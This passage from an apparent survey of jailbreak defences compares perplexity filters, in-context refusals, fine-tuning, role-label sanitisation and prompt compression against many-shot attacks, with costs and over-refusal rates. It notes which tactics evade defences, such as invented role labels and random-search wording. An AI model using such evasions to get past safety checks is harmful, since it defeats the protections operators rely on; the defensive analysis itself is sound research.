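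In the study's tests, the perplexity filter led to full refusals of 43% to 45% of the everyday questions on all six models, and on Llama it stopped almost no unsafe requests. These figures are a strong argument against the study's recommendation to use the filter as the safest default for general-purpose assistants, which is based on how little it affects accuracy.

In-Context Defense shows that running time can be a misleading measure of efficiency. The example refusals added about 50 tokens to each prompt, yet all six models finished sooner because they wrote shorter answers. On Llama, the average answer shrank from 504 to 408 tokens. Shorter answers save money, but they don't help a user who needed the longer answer.

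In-Context Defense also had inconsistent effects, reducing the share of unsafe requests answered on three models and increasing it on the other three. The largest increase was on Mistral, from 28% to 35%. The requests were plainly worded and the study didn't include many-shot attacks, so it provides more evidence about the drawbacks of defences than about their strength against such attacks.

### Fine-tuning and input sanitisation

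A developer can also train a model to resist many-shot attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some contained up to 65 hostile shots followed by a good reply, either a refusal or an answer without insults. Others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, meant to preserve the model's ability to chat and to learn from examples.

The researchers also tested input sanitisation, which strips role labels from the user's text. Attackers can switch to invented labels, so the researchers trained and tested the model on those too. The table gives the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate at the longest attack tested (28 shots for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others).

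| Attack | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Insults | 96 | 73 | 0 | 1 |

Sanitisation alone nearly eliminated harmful answers but did much less against insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect the small model had trouble understanding the invented labels. If so, sanitisation would help less on larger models. They think the invented labels in their training examples explain why fine-tuning worked better for them than for Anil and colleagues.

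Fine-tuning adds no tokens to a request. It also reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench, a test with harmless prompts that look toxic, and did not significantly change conversation scores on MT-Bench. In long harmless conversations, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's reply better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%, mainly, it seems, because of style. The main practical obstacle is that fine-tuning requires changing the model, which customers of a commercial model usually can't do.

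The tests also used short prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, while Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on 128,000 tokens. For the first set of harmful questions, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to succeed against the fine-tuned model at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. On the other three sets, more shots didn't make the bad reply more probable after fine-tuning, so the attack might not have succeeded at any length.

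### Responding to new attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed adapting a defence after seeing only a few examples of a new attack. Chen, Wei and colleagues borrowed the idea of a quick response, and prompts for testing it, but they add refusals to a store instead of training.

Chen, Wei and colleagues describe Rapid Response as fine-tuning the language model itself, and object that repeated fine-tuning is expensive and can make the model forget other abilities. An operator with several models would have to repeat the work for each. These objections are much weaker if the defender trains only a small separate classifier to screen requests, because the answering model stays the same. They also claim that their method is more robust than Rapid Response, but they report no direct comparison.

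### Prompt compression

Another defence that needs little compute is to tell the model what the user wants when a request is disguised. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick out the words in a prompt that express the user's intention. It might reduce a long story about a detective who trades in forbidden goods to a plan for selling illegal goods online. The defence puts this short version in the system prompt and leaves the user's text unchanged.

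The defence cut average attack success from 35% to 1% across four kinds of jailbreak on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time on any model. It added 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds on average, compared with 4,260 tokens for SmoothLLM. GPT-4's average score on four ordinary tests rose from 69.7 to 72.0. It refused none of the questions, but ordinary tests are weak evidence about over-refusal.

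The same experiments show how much a defence's strength can depend on the attack. On GPT-3.5, the perplexity filter reduced the success rate of GCG's odd character strings from 47% to 0%. An attack that finds its wording by random search still succeeded 62% of the time against the same filter.

Li and colleagues didn't test many-shot attacks, and their method may not suit such long prompts. The compressor reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so it would have to split a 70,000-token attack into 137 pieces. In the tests, compressed prompts were about 11% as long as the originals. At that ratio, the compressed attack would add 7,700 tokens to the system prompt, probably including hundreds of harmful requests. Including this text might warn the model or strengthen the attack.

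### When retrieval pays for itself

An operator can retrieve refusals for every request, or only for requests that a cheaper check flags as suspicious. The better choice depends mostly on how much of the traffic is hostile. By the earlier stopping rule, retrieval on every request pays for itself when

p > (k + r · U) / (Δ · H + r · U)

Here k is the cost per request of the search and the added tokens. As before, p is the share of attacks, r the rise in over-refusal, U the value of a helpful answer, Δ the fall in attack success, and H the harm from a successful attack.

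This calculation uses the invented prices from the earlier example: $100 per successful attack, $0.50 per wrongful refusal and $1 per million input tokens. If four example refusals and their instruction take 500 tokens per request, they cost $500 per million requests. If the search costs another $500, and retrieval causes five extra refusals per 1,000 harmless requests at a cost of $2,500, the total is $3,500 per million requests.

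Safety Context Retrieval lowered attack success by an average of about 29 percentage points across the seven attacks tested, so in this example it prevents $29 of harm per attack. Retrieving for every request therefore saves more than it costs if more than about one request in 8,300 is an attack.

Li and colleagues' results suggest plausible error rates for the cheaper check. They trained a small jailbreak detector for comparison, which cut average attack success from 35% to 6% and wrongly rejected 2.1% of harmless test questions. If a similar check costs $100 per million requests, catches 83% of attacks, and flags 2.1% of harmless requests, then retrieving only for flagged requests costs about $174 per million requests, including the check, and prevents about $24 of harm per attack. The table shows the net benefit per million requests.

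| Attacks per million requests | Retrieve for every request | Retrieve for flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −$2,050 | $1,030 |
| 300 | $5,200 | $7,050 |
| 1,000 | $25,500 | $23,900 |

With these assumptions, checking first is worthwhile between about 7 and about 675 attacks per million requests. Above that upper limit, about one request in 1,500, the harm from attacks that the check misses exceeds the costs it saves, so the operator should retrieve examples for every request.

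This threshold depends on how well the check works. If attackers learn to evade the check and it catches only half of their attacks, retrieving for every request becomes better at about 229 attacks per million. The check may also flag the same requests that retrieval would make the model wrongly refuse. If all of the extra refusals fell on flagged requests, checking first would not prevent any of them, and the threshold would drop to about 178.

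Plain many-shot attacks should be easier to flag than most jailbreaks, because few harmless messages contain dozens of questions and answers. An operator might only need to count the question-answer pairs, but the count has to cover the whole prompt. Checking only the user's message would miss hostile examples retrieved from the store.

At the same prices, SafeEnd's token cost matters little. Its refusal takes perhaps 30 tokens, or $30 per million requests. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured increases in over-refusal of 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, which would cost $1,000 to $8,000 per million requests. Ordinary traffic would probably lead to fewer over-refusals than tests designed to detect them, but 60 extra refusals per million requests would cost as much as the tokens.
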